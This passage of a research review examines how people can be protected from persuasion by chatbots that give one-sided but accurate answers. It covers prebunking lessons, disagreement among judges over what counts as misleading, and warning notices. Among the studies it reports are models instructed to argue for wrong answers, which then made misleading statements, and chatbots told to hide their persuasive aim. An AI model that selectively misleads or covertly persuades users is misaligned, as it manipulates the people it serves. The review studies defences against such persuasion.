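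Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, ran a much larger experiment around the 2024 American presidential election. From 24 October to 4 November, 5,432 registered voters took part, and 4,385 of them answered a second survey after the election, between 11 and 15 November. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided a lesson rebutting rumours about either votes by non-citizens or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Nine in ten people were assigned to a chatbot, which followed a script but could answer questions, and the rest to an article with the same content. A control group got similar material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

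The lesson immediately lowered belief in these rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reduction was still 0.20 points after the election. People in the control group believed the rumours slightly more after reading the articles, while people who had taken the lesson believed them slightly less. The lesson also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but this effect was no longer significant after the election. By then, Republicans had become much more confident because their candidate had won, which made any effect of the lesson harder to detect.

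The lesson also reduced belief in rumours it had not covered. People who had learned about the voter rolls, for example, believed the rumours about non-citizens less. The effect on these other rumours was 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election, larger than the effect on the rumours the lesson rebutted. This may be because people had just read two articles supporting the rumours in their own lesson, but none supporting the others. The chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security, which would count against either kind of rumour. These results are better evidence of transfer than the Bad News headlines provide, although both sets of rumours were about election fraud.

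After the election, people still believed the rumours less, but the second survey only repeated the questions, so it didn't test whether they could still resist a new attack. The chatbot and the article worked about equally well, but only 624 people were assigned to the article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. This evidence gives no strong reason to pay for a chatbot conversation instead of using an article.

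Neither experiment tested whether people could resist a slanted chatbot. In both, the chatbot taught the lesson and the misinformation came in an article or essay. Unlike an essay, a chatbot may answer a good objection with more accurate facts that all support the same side, and neither lesson gave people practice with that.

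## From spotting falsehoods to noticing selective evidence

In an invented example, a father asks a chatbot about a private school near his home. The chatbot could mislead him in several ways, and each leaves a clue in a different place:

| The chatbot's answer | What is wrong with it | Where the father could find the clue |
|---|---|---|
| "All of last year's leavers went to university." | Only 60 per cent did | In the school's published figures |
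| "Only parents who don't care use the state school." | It insults people and gives no reason | In the wording |
| "Inspectors called the school 'outstanding'." | They wrote that it had "outstanding repairs" | In the inspectors' report |
| "Maths results have risen for three years, and the average class has 17 pupils." | Both facts are true, but the school now asks its weakest pupils to leave before the exam | In records that the answer never mentions |

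The father can look up the university figures, take offence at the insult or read the sentence that the quotation came from. But the answer about maths results and class sizes is calm, and checking its two facts will only show that both are right. To notice the problem, he has to know something that isn't in the answer, such as how a school can raise its average without teaching any better. Otherwise, he needs a habit of asking what other evidence exists, which most prebunking lessons don't teach.

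### Clues in the wording

Researchers tend to study persuasion techniques that are visible in the text of a message. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) searched 7,240 paragraphs about climate change from online media with a program trained to detect such techniques. They picked seven that were common and that the program could detect well enough, including name-calling, loaded language and appeals to authority. None of the seven involves leaving out evidence, which a program can't detect by examining one paragraph at a time.

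Bruns and colleagues then showed true and false statements about climate change to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland, and added the techniques to some of the statements. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true statements. Appeals to authority and false choices increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones, but name-calling lowered agreement with both. Most people in these countries already accept that the climate is changing, so agreement with the true statements had more room to fall than to rise.

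Even so, the result suggests that many people rate a claim lower when it is put in embellished language, even without training. A selective answer in plain language avoids that lower rating. Chatbots mostly persuade with facts and reasons, so their one-sided answers will usually be plainly worded.

### Lessons about manipulation

Existing lessons could still help, because technique-based lessons teach people to ask whether a message is manipulative, and a true message can be manipulative. In *Misleading But Not Fake*, Maertens, Said and colleagues (2023) distinguish explicit misinformation, which is false outright, from implied misinformation, which is misleading. They note that misleading content is much more common, and that researchers know little about who believes it.

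None of the five videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues was about selective evidence, but one was about false dichotomies, which mislead people by leaving out other options. However, people can look for the words "either" and "or", and most can think of a third option for themselves, whereas the father can't work out the school's policy on weak pupils just by thinking about it.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied what people learn from a lesson on manipulation techniques. Their game, Bad Vaxx, covers four that are common in vaccine misinformation: emotional storytelling, fake expertise, conspiracy theories and the naturalistic fallacy (the assumption that natural things are better). Each technique has its own character, such as the storyteller Ann McDotal. Players fight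 the characters in one version of the game and help them in another. A control group played Tetris.

In the third of their studies, 1,079 Americans played the game and then judged 16 headlines. The researchers wrote both manipulative and plain headlines for true claims and for false ones. One false, manipulative headline claimed that a vaccine contained "luciferin" at a strength of 66.6 and asked what "they" were hiding. Its plain counterpart made the false claim about luciferin without hinting at a conspiracy. Participants decided whether each headline was true, whether it was manipulative and which technique, if any, it used.

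Players gave the right answer about the technique 53 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the control group, a difference of nearly one headline in 16. They did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, which is to be expected because the game teaches techniques rather than facts about vaccines. They also did not do significantly better on the simpler question of whether a headline was manipulative, although the study may have been too small to detect an improvement.

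Appel and colleagues report no separate result for headlines that were true but manipulative, the ones most like a one-sided accurate answer. In an unplanned analysis, they found that players improved at naming the techniques in manipulative headlines, but these included both true and false ones, so the gain could have come from either. People who had fought the characters also became more sceptical of headlines that were both false and manipulative, but not of headlines that were true and plain. These two kinds are the easiest to judge, because checking for falsehood and checking for manipulation lead to the same answer. Even the true manipulative headlines had a clue in their wording, because each used one of the four techniques.

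### Out-of-context posts in 12 countries

A lesson on taking things out of context should come closer to teaching people to notice selective evidence, because in both cases people are misled by what is missing. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. One was about decontextualisation, which they describe as leaving out essential context. The others were about scapegoating and discrediting people through personal attacks.

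About three months after the elections, 19,735 people aged 45 or over watched one of the videos or a control video of the footballer Lionel Messi's career highlights. The main versions lasted 50 seconds, and some people in France, Germany and Italy saw 20-second versions. Everyone then rated a series of posts from 1 to 7 for how manipulative they were, and chose each post's technique from four options, including "none of the above". Each manipulative post had a harmless counterpart on the same subject, and each person saw one of the two at random.

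Decontextualisation was the hardest technique to recognise. Across all the groups, people named it in 36 per cent of the posts that used it, compared with 53 per cent for scapegoating and 58 per cent for discrediting. Guessing would have produced 25 per cent. Yet people rated the decontextualised posts about as manipulative as the scapegoating ones (4.48 and 4.49), so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The term itself may have made the technique harder to identify, since the researchers acknowledge that some of their translated terms stayed close to the English.

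The table shows how each 50-second video changed people's answers about its own technique, in standard deviations, compared with the control video:

| | Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the technique in manipulative posts | +0.36 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Recognising harmless posts as harmless | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than harmless ones | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
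| Confidence in spotting the technique | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.11 |

People learned to recognise decontextualisation about as well as scapegoating, although they found it harder at first. But every video also led people to see manipulation techniques in harmless posts.

Biddlestone and colleagues report a gain of 0.35 from the decontextualisation video on a combined score they call technique discernment. The score is a poor measure of discernment because it rises when people become more suspicious of all posts, which signal detection theory treats as response bias. It is the percentage of manipulative posts a person labelled correctly minus the percentage of harmless posts they labelled correctly. Someone who got 40 per cent of each right would score 0. If a lesson made this person quicker to suspect a technique, so that they got 50 per cent of the manipulative posts and 30 per cent of the harmless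 ones right, their score would rise to 20, although they would be making as many mistakes as before.

Judging from how widely people's scores varied, the decontextualisation video led them to label roughly 12 more of every hundred manipulative posts correctly, but roughly 7 fewer of every hundred harmless ones. The net gain is less than half the first figure. The ratings from 1 to 7 give a clearer result, because people rated manipulative posts slightly higher after the video and harmless ones about the same. However, when the researchers analysed each country separately, they found better ratings for the techniques in only five.

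The loss of confidence need not be a bad sign. The researchers suggest that people felt less sure because quotations, images and arguments can all lose their context in different ways. People often failed to recognise the technique, so some extra doubt about their ability was probably justified. A lesson on selective evidence might also lower confidence, and evaluators who measure success by confidence could mistake that for failure.

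The posts were easier to judge than a selective answer because people could find the problem within the post itself. In the researchers' example, a photograph of a peaceful scene appears under the headline "Violent protest against the law!" People can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the protest. A selective version would show a photograph of real violence and leave out that it involved a dozen people in a crowd of thousands. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to look for conflicts between the parts of a message, but it doesn't show that they can notice what the message leaves out.

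### Accurate quotations in the wrong proportion

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested 714 Americans on a lesson against false balance, which means giving equal space to sides with unequal support. They wrote a news article in which some scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the planet and others rejected it.

Before reading the article, some people learned how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make scientists seem divided. This lesson taught the technique with an example from another subject. Others read that several studies had found 97 per cent agreement among climate scientists. A third group read both texts, a fourth read only the article, and a control group read nothing. Everyone estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree:

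| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Lesson on false balance, then article | 70.0% |
| The 97 per cent figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

The lesson appears to have cancelled the effect of the article, but the evidence for this is modest. Cook and colleagues found that the lesson made no significant difference across all four groups that read the article, because it added nothing for people who also had the 97 per cent figure. Among people without the figure, it raised the estimate by 6.5 points. Judging by the published averages, the margin of error is nearly six points either way, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

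People who took the lesson also trusted the dissenting scientists less, while their trust in climate scientists hardly changed. This is encouraging because they had not become less trusting of everyone in the article.

Still, the lesson only brought people back to about where the control group was, which was far from the truth. Once they knew how false balance works, they could tell that the article was a poor guide to scientific opinion, but not what scientists thought. People who knew the figure came much closer, even after reading the misleading article. The woman reading about herbal tea needed the missing studies for the same reason.

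The figure may have held up so well because the article never disputed it. Cook and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment, a text that openly denied the consensus cancelled the benefit of hearing about it. Their own article only implied that scientists were divided. A one-sided accurate answer also misleads by implication, so giving people a summary of the evidence beforehand might protect them fairly well, at least until a chatbot disputes the summary.

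Their second experiment used a real text that misleads with a large number. The Oregon Petition, which denies that humans are disrupting the climate, has more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees. These signatories were only about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 10.6 million science graduates the United States had produced since 1970, and over 99 per cent of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. The petition's promoters leave out both facts, which readers need to judge the number.

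The lesson showed people an old advertisement in which 20,679 doctors endorsed a cigarette brand. It explained how advertisers use people who seem to be experts and said that opponents of climate science do the same, but it did not mention the petition. The experiment had 392 participants. The petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 54.5 to 44.5 per cent, but people who took the lesson before seeing the petition gave an average of 51.6 per cent.

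Neither the petition nor the lesson had a significant effect on the average estimate. The clearest result was among strong supporters of free markets, whom the petition moved furthest from accepting climate science. The lesson prevented this. This is one of the better signs that a general lesson can prepare people for a technically accurate but misleading number in another field. However, the cigarette advertisement closely resembled the petition. People had just seen thousands of doctors lend their names to a doubtful claim, then saw thousands of science graduates do the same.

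### Lessons on faulty arguments and cherry-picking

Informal fallacies are arguments that sound reasonable but do not support their conclusion. *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* reports an experiment in which a short online lesson made people better at recognising them. People who were better at recognising fallacies also tended to be better at telling real news from fake. But those who took the lesson did no better on the news than a comparison group, who took a lesson about fake news instead. Learning about fallacies may still be useful, since both lessons may have helped. But the experiment shows that people can become better at spotting a fault in an argument without gaining an advantage in judging what to believe.

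Cherry-picking is harder to teach as a single fault because the word covers many practices. *Corporations' use and misuse of evidence to influence health policy*, a case study of the debate over taxes on sugary drinks, describes it as highlighting studies that support a predetermined conclusion while ignoring contradictory and usually stronger evidence. Its authors think the loose use of the term shows how common the practice is but hides how inventively people choose their evidence.

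One of their examples is a technique they call "hen's teeth", which means citing an obscure study with unusual results. Coca-Cola and a drinks industry body cited a conference presentation to support the claim that people who give up sugary drinks switch to other high-calorie products. The study behind it was narrow and too small to support a claim about a whole population. A reader could have confirmed that the study existed, but would have had to know the other research to see that its results were unusual.

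The right question depends on how someone selected the evidence. If they cite an unusual study, the reader should ask what the other studies found. If a graph starts in a good year, the reader should ask what happened earlier. The father would have to ask how many pupils sat the exam. A lesson that defines cherry-picking and gives one example may not prepare people for other kinds of selection. *Citizens Versus the Internet* lists this as a general limit of inoculation, which it calls ineffective against deceptive techniques that people do not expect.

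Inoculation against one technique probably gives some protection against others. In the 12-country study, the decontextualisation video also improved people's ratings of scapegoating and discrediting posts, although it did not cover those techniques. But all of these posts had some visible oddity, and the video may have made people more alert to oddities in general. That would help little with a well-written answer that has none.

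### Judges disagree about what is misleading

Teaching people to recognise a technique requires deciding which examples use it. A fact-checker can usually determine whether a claim is false, but even careful judges often disagree about whether a claim is misleading.

Jones and colleagues studied conversations in which an AI assistant argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Two of the researchers independently recorded which strategies appeared in a sample of 140 conversations. One category was misleading statements, which were technically true but would encourage the other person to choose the wrong answer. The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.36 for misleading statements and between 0.48 and 0.86 for every other category.

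If each judge called half of the conversations misleading, for example, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 would mean that they agreed on 68 per cent. A language model that labelled all 3,563 conversations also performed worst on this category.

Unlike chatbot users, the judges also knew the correct answers to the questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. On a question like free buses, they would first have to agree on what a fair reader should conclude. Some of the judges' disagreement may come from a vague category, and a stricter definition could reduce it. But a teacher who marks exercises on misleading answers should still expect to have to defend some of the marks.

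The same analysis suggests that the problem is worth addressing, although the low agreement makes the figures uncertain. When models argued for a wrong answer, 68 per cent of their conversations contained misleading statements, compared with 5 per cent when they argued for the right one. People were also more likely to be persuaded in conversations with misleading statements. The researchers didn't assign the strategies at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. When arguing for wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 made misleading statements more often than its predecessor GPT-4.5 (84 against 66 per cent), while both made false statements nearly every time.

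However, only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4 per cent) contained misleading statements but no false ones. People who learned to catch false statements would therefore have had some warning in nearly all of these conversations. On a question like free buses, where a model can draw on many true facts, they might get no warning.

### Every answer leaves something out

A critic could object that all communication is selective. A doctor's leaflet leaves out most of the research on a drug, and so does a balanced chatbot answer. People who are taught that selection is a manipulation technique could use that idea to dismiss any argument they dislike.

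Some scientists already complain about unfair accusations of cherry-picking. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, part of a dispute about research on species that spread to new places, defends a critical article against this charge. The article cited 80 books and papers. Its defenders reply that one can accuse almost any author of cherry-picking, because every article has limited room for words and references. They also think that some biologists make the accusation when they meet facts they would rather not address. The defenders had an interest in saying so, but they are right that the accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove.

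The evidence on existing lessons partly supports the objection. After watching the videos in the 12-country study, people were more likely to see a technique in harmless posts. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found in a *Supplementary analyses appendix* that people rated true news as less reliable after playing Bad News, as some earlier studies had also found. Those lessons dealt with techniques that many honest messages do not use. A careless lesson on selection could do more damage, because every honest message selects what to include.

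The choice of examples matters too. *Epistemic Health, Epistemic Immunity and Epistemic Inoculation*, a philosophical paper, observes that teachers and researchers usually take their examples of bad reasoning from conspiracy theorists, creationists, supporters of homeopathy and people who deny climate science. It raises the concern that this could accidentally inoculate people against the wrong things. Someone who has only seen cranks cite evidence selectively may not expect it from a polite chatbot with accurate figures, and may be too quick to suspect it in anyone who sounds like a crank.

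The objection does not rule out teaching about selection, because leaving out a fact is misleading only when that fact would change a fair reader's conclusion. In judging whether the school's maths teaching has improved, the number of pupils who sat the exam matters and the age of the sports hall does not. A lesson could teach this by pairing answers that leave out unimportant facts with answers that leave out important ones, and asking people to tell them apart. Guo and colleagues used a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false, and the lesson could include a similar reminder that leaving something out does not by itself make an answer misleading.

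People also need to learn a different response. Most lessons on misinformation rightly reward them for rejecting false claims, but a one-sided accurate answer contains true facts that are worth keeping. The father should go on believing that the average class has 17 pupils and that the maths results have risen, but he should find out who took the exam before concluding that the school teaches maths well.

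## Warnings before or during a chatbot session

A warning takes much less time and effort than a lesson. An operator can put a few sentences above the chat window, and a user can read them in less than half a minute. In several experiments, such notices made people much harder to persuade. It is far less clear whether they help people tell a slanted answer from a fair one.

If the resident asking about free buses first reads a notice that chatbots may argue for one side, she might ask what happened to car traffic in the neighbouring city, or accept the figures but put off her conclusion. She might also believe everything the chatbot says a little less, including any fair points. Each reaction leaves her less persuaded, so an experiment that measures only how far her opinion moves can't distinguish them.

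### A notice about selective answers

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a notice that comes close to describing a one-sided but accurate answer. The American participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that the models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than informing people. They also read that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models' answers can be slanted or leave things out, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

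The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 people. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly told the model to rely on either facts or emotional appeals. People answered four questions about housing before and after the discussion, and chose which of two charities with different views on housing should receive $100. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or limits on imports, with Grok 4.5. Some saw an extra line stating which side the researchers had told the model to argue for.

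The chatbot argued against whatever view a person had started with, except that the researchers chose its side at random for people near the middle of the scale. The table shows how much less people moved towards the chatbot's side if they had seen a warning:

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in movement (points out of 100) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General notice | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
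| Fifteen questions | General notice | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen questions | General notice plus the chatbot's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, though the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that a moderate effect is possible. The result is plausible because people can tell which side a chatbot is on within a reply or two when it argues against their view.

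Orchinik and Rand also found that the warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent compared with no warning, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. They detected no difference in this effect between topics or between factual and emotional styles of argument.

"About half" is a rough figure, however. Unwarned people moved 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side on average, and the warnings reduced this by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The researchers got a higher percentage because they calculated one for each of 32 comparisons and then averaged these, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The 8.42 points are also not all persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them in between, and the researchers counted a milder answer as movement towards the chatbot. This drift should have been the same with and without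 a warning, so it doesn't distort the difference in points, but it does make the percentage look smaller than it would otherwise.

The warnings did not measurably reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100 compared with the control group, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings protected people against political persuasion in particular. This evidence is only indirect, because someone can keep trusting AI with recipes and homework while discounting everything one chatbot says about housing, including its fair points.

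Both experiments measured opinions right after the conversation, so they don't show whether a notice still works a week later or after many conversations. Every chatbot was instructed to persuade, and none gave a balanced answer or argued for something widely considered good for people, such as vaccination. Orchinik and Rand suggest studying such beneficial persuasion in future research. They don't report checking whether the chatbots' claims were accurate. Because the notice mentions mistakes as well as selective information, some people may have resisted persuasion because they suspected factual errors.

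### A warning that protected mistakes

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report an experiment in which the chatbot argued for the better-supported side. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they recruited Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. Of those who answered the first questions, 93 per cent held at least one of the beliefs.

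Each of the 2,144 participants had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, the model from Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment, about one of their mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison told the model to persuade people of the economists' consensus and to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically. They also told it to be truthful and not to invent evidence. It probably still made some errors, as a chatbot did when Costello and colleagues gave it a similar instruction, but its answers should have been one-sided and mostly accurate.

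Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter saw a general notice that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral, so people should treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw one of him with Trump.

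Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general notice made no detectable difference. Agreement fell by 0.93 points among people who had read about slanted sources, 23 per cent less than without a warning, and by 0.86 points among those who had also read about Altman, 28 per cent less. The share who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4 per cent without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the strongest one, so about one person in eight kept at least some of a mistaken belief that they would otherwise have abandoned.

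DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that warned people might stop listening, so they examined the transcripts. A language model compared the conversations in pairs and judged which person was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they were no more dismissive. This reaction is consistent with McGuire's theory, because the warning got people to build their own case, although in this experiment they were defending a mistaken belief.

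Calling these beliefs mistakes may be too simple, because someone who believes in buying American goods may be thinking of jobs in their town, while the economists' answer concerns the wealth of the whole country. The effect was close to zero for two of the six beliefs, but the groups for single beliefs were too small to show whether the effect really differed between them. Still, the warning about the messenger clearly made people more resistant to arguments that most specialists consider sound.

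The strongest warning was itself one-sided but accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true information and genuine photographs of Altman, but showed members of each party only the facts that made him look like an opponent. After the experiment, they told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive. Politicians who attack chatbots as biased will not add that caveat, and they could use similar facts to keep their supporters from accepting correct answers.

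This warning also lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and people's willingness to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again by 0.20. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust, perhaps because their notice was about what someone can make a chatbot do, whereas this one was an accusation against a particular product and the man behind it.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

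Warnings failed altogether with a different kind of tool, a writing assistant that suggests how to continue a text. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by the information scientist Mor Naaman and his colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote short essays on public issues. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it breaks the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This is a contestable argument, so the experiments concern slant in general and not the selection of true facts.

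People who had the slanted assistant moved almost half a point closer to its side on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Science News. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its side. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions did as plain text, so part of the effect came from writing with it. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

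Naaman's team warned some people beforehand and told others afterwards, and neither reduced the influence. Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." But Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that his team had told people that the AI would be biased, or had been, "and nothing helped". The difference matters because a notice about bias is considerably more pointed than a reminder to check facts.

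### Alerts on slanted search results

Search engines can also influence people without arguing with them, and warnings did reduce that influence. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) built an imitation search engine with 30 real web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the two main candidates for prime minister in the 2015 British election. Everyone could open all 30 pages, but the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first and those most favourable to Miliband last, a second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages for the two men alternately.

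The 3,600 participants said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes, and then said again. The researchers measured the increase in votes for the candidate whom the search results favoured. His votes rose by 39.0 per cent without any alert, by 22.1 per cent when a banner above the results stated that the ranking favoured him, and by 13.8 per cent when each result also carried a mark showing whom it favoured. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect. Giving both sides equal space suited a close race, but it would mislead people about a question on which the evidence is lopsided.

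Most searchers open only the first few results, but people who saw an alert beside each result spent more time further down the list, especially around the sixteenth result, the first to favour the other candidate. A warned searcher could therefore find the other candidate's case by clicking a lower result. The resident using a chatbot has no list of what it left out, so she would have to think of the right question herself.

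Participants who noticed the slant without an alert were swayed more than those who did not. When asked whether anything about the results had bothered them, 8.1 per cent of people without an alert mentioned bias. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent among them and by 36.8 per cent among the rest. Those who noticed the slant may have taken the large number of favourable pages as a sign that he was the better candidate. With the simple banner, people who mentioned bias moved slightly less than the others. Noticing a slant seems to help little unless people also understand that it is not evidence about the candidate.

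These results may not transfer well to a real election. About 86 per cent of the participants were Americans choosing between British politicians, and they knew little about Miliband in particular, so their preferences were probably easy to change in either direction. The detailed marks also led more people to move away from the favoured candidate, which suggests that some were reacting against the attempt to influence them as well as reading more widely.

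### Why warnings work in some cases

The wording of the notice accounts for part of the difference between these results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives the clearest evidence, because only the notice differed between its groups. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. This follows the approach of a European Union law that now requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

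Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the instructions disclosed. The label probably failed because people learned nothing from it, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions contained several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Disclosing them worked about as well on people who already supported the policy as on those who opposed it.

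Here are the results side by side:

| Source | Tool | What people learned from the notice | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency* | Chatbot | It is an AI | None detectable |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Chatbot | No AI is perfectly neutral | None detectable |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Chatbot | It leans towards the other party | Cut by 23 to 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbot | Someone can prompt it to persuade, and it may be selective | Cut by about half |
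| *Toward Meaningful Transparency* | Chatbot | Its side, method and instructions | Cut by about half |
| Epstein and colleagues | Search engine | The ranking favours a named candidate | Cut by 43 to 65% |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants* | Writing assistant | It may be biased or wrong | None detectable |

Chatbot notices that mentioned only the limits of AI had no effect, while those that mentioned a motive or a side worked. This would explain why Orchinik and Rand's general notice, which described deliberate persuasion, succeeded and DiGiuseppe and Robison's, which credited the companies with trying to reduce bias, failed. Nobody has tested the two notices on the same people. Epstein and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment on searches for vaccine information, in which generic warnings about misleading pages had little or no effect unless they came with clear factual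 information.

The wording of the warnings doesn't obviously explain the writing-assistant results, if Naaman's team did tell people that the AI was biased. The topics don't explain them either, since Orchinik and Rand's 15 questions and the essay topics both included the death penalty, and both covered public issues on which people already know some of the arguments.

A more likely reason for a warning to fail is that people write the words themselves. Someone who accepts a suggestion has presented its argument as their own, and a warning about the machine may not undo that. Yet people who rejected every suggestion also moved towards the assistant's side. They may have been too busy writing to defend themselves. In the forewarning studies that Wood and Quinn pooled, a warning normally reduced persuasion, by 0.38 standard deviations across 17 studies. In three studies where people did an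 unrelated task between the warning and the message, it had no significant effect. Composing an essay could interfere with a warning in the same way, much as Enke's participants forgot the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were hard to add up. Naaman told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

It may also matter that a chatbot argues openly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, people who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. A writing assistant gives users no argument to answer, because its suggestions complete their own sentences. But a search ranking doesn't argue either, and alerts worked there. Perhaps warnings help when people can act on them, by objecting in a chat or opening another page in a search. People writing an essay can only reject the suggestion, and that did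 not protect them. No experiment has given the same warning to users of different tools, so this remains a guess.

### Discounting or discernment

Wood and Quinn concluded that people who resist a message after a warning are mostly defending what they already think, rather than judging the message better. Warned people used the time before the message to collect reasons for their own view and objections to the other one. Resistance was somewhat stronger, at 0.64 standard deviations, when researchers asked people to write down their thoughts before the message. It was much stronger on topics that affected people directly, such as a new exam at their own university, than on other topics (0.92 against 0.01). Whether the message used strong or weak arguments made no significant difference to how well the warning worked, though there were few studies to compare.

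The pooled studies can't show whether warned people treat a fair message differently, because every message opposed people's existing views and Wood and Quinn left out studies in which the message argued both sides. All the warnings came within 15 minutes of the message. Measuring a warning's effect before the conversation starts is also risky. When the subject mattered little to people, a warning moved them towards the speaker's side by 0.41 standard deviations before they received the message. Wood and Quinn think that people agreed early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message.

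The chatbot experiments leave the same gap. Orchinik and Rand's political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides and no agreed answer, so moving less is not necessarily better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment there was a better-supported answer, and warned people moved less towards it. Warnings had a larger effect with slanted chatbots (48 per cent) than with truthful ones (28 per cent), but this is not reliable evidence of discernment, because the warnings, topics and scales all differed and both chatbots argued for only one side. Users of the writing assistants neither discounted the suggestions nor judged them more accurately.

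The practical difference can be large. Suppose the resident starts at 50 on a scale of support for free buses, and a balanced answer would move her to 54 but a one-sided one would move her to 62. A warning that halves the effect of anything she reads would leave her at 56 after the one-sided answer, six points closer to where the full evidence would put her. After the balanced answer, it would leave her at 52, two points too low. With these invented numbers, the warning does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of the answers she gets are one-sided. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely differs between a campaign's chatbot and a general assistant.

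A notice that appears above every answer doesn't help a user tell one-sided answers from balanced ones. The search alerts did, because people who saw the alternating results read that the page did not appear to favour either candidate. Searchers could discount the slanted pages without judging the slant themselves. Similar alerts for chatbots would need a person or program that knows when an answer is one-sided. For some answers the operator does know, because it wrote the instructions that caused the slant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* recommends that any rule on disclosing such instructions be binding and open to audit, since a company could otherwise publish a misleading version. The rule would also miss answers that are one-sided because of how the user phrased the question.

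Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigns. People who saw the instructions felt colder towards the chatbot and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health service that openly uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination could expect the same reaction, even if everything the chatbot told people was true and fairly chosen.

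## AI literacy lessons and aids for finding the other side

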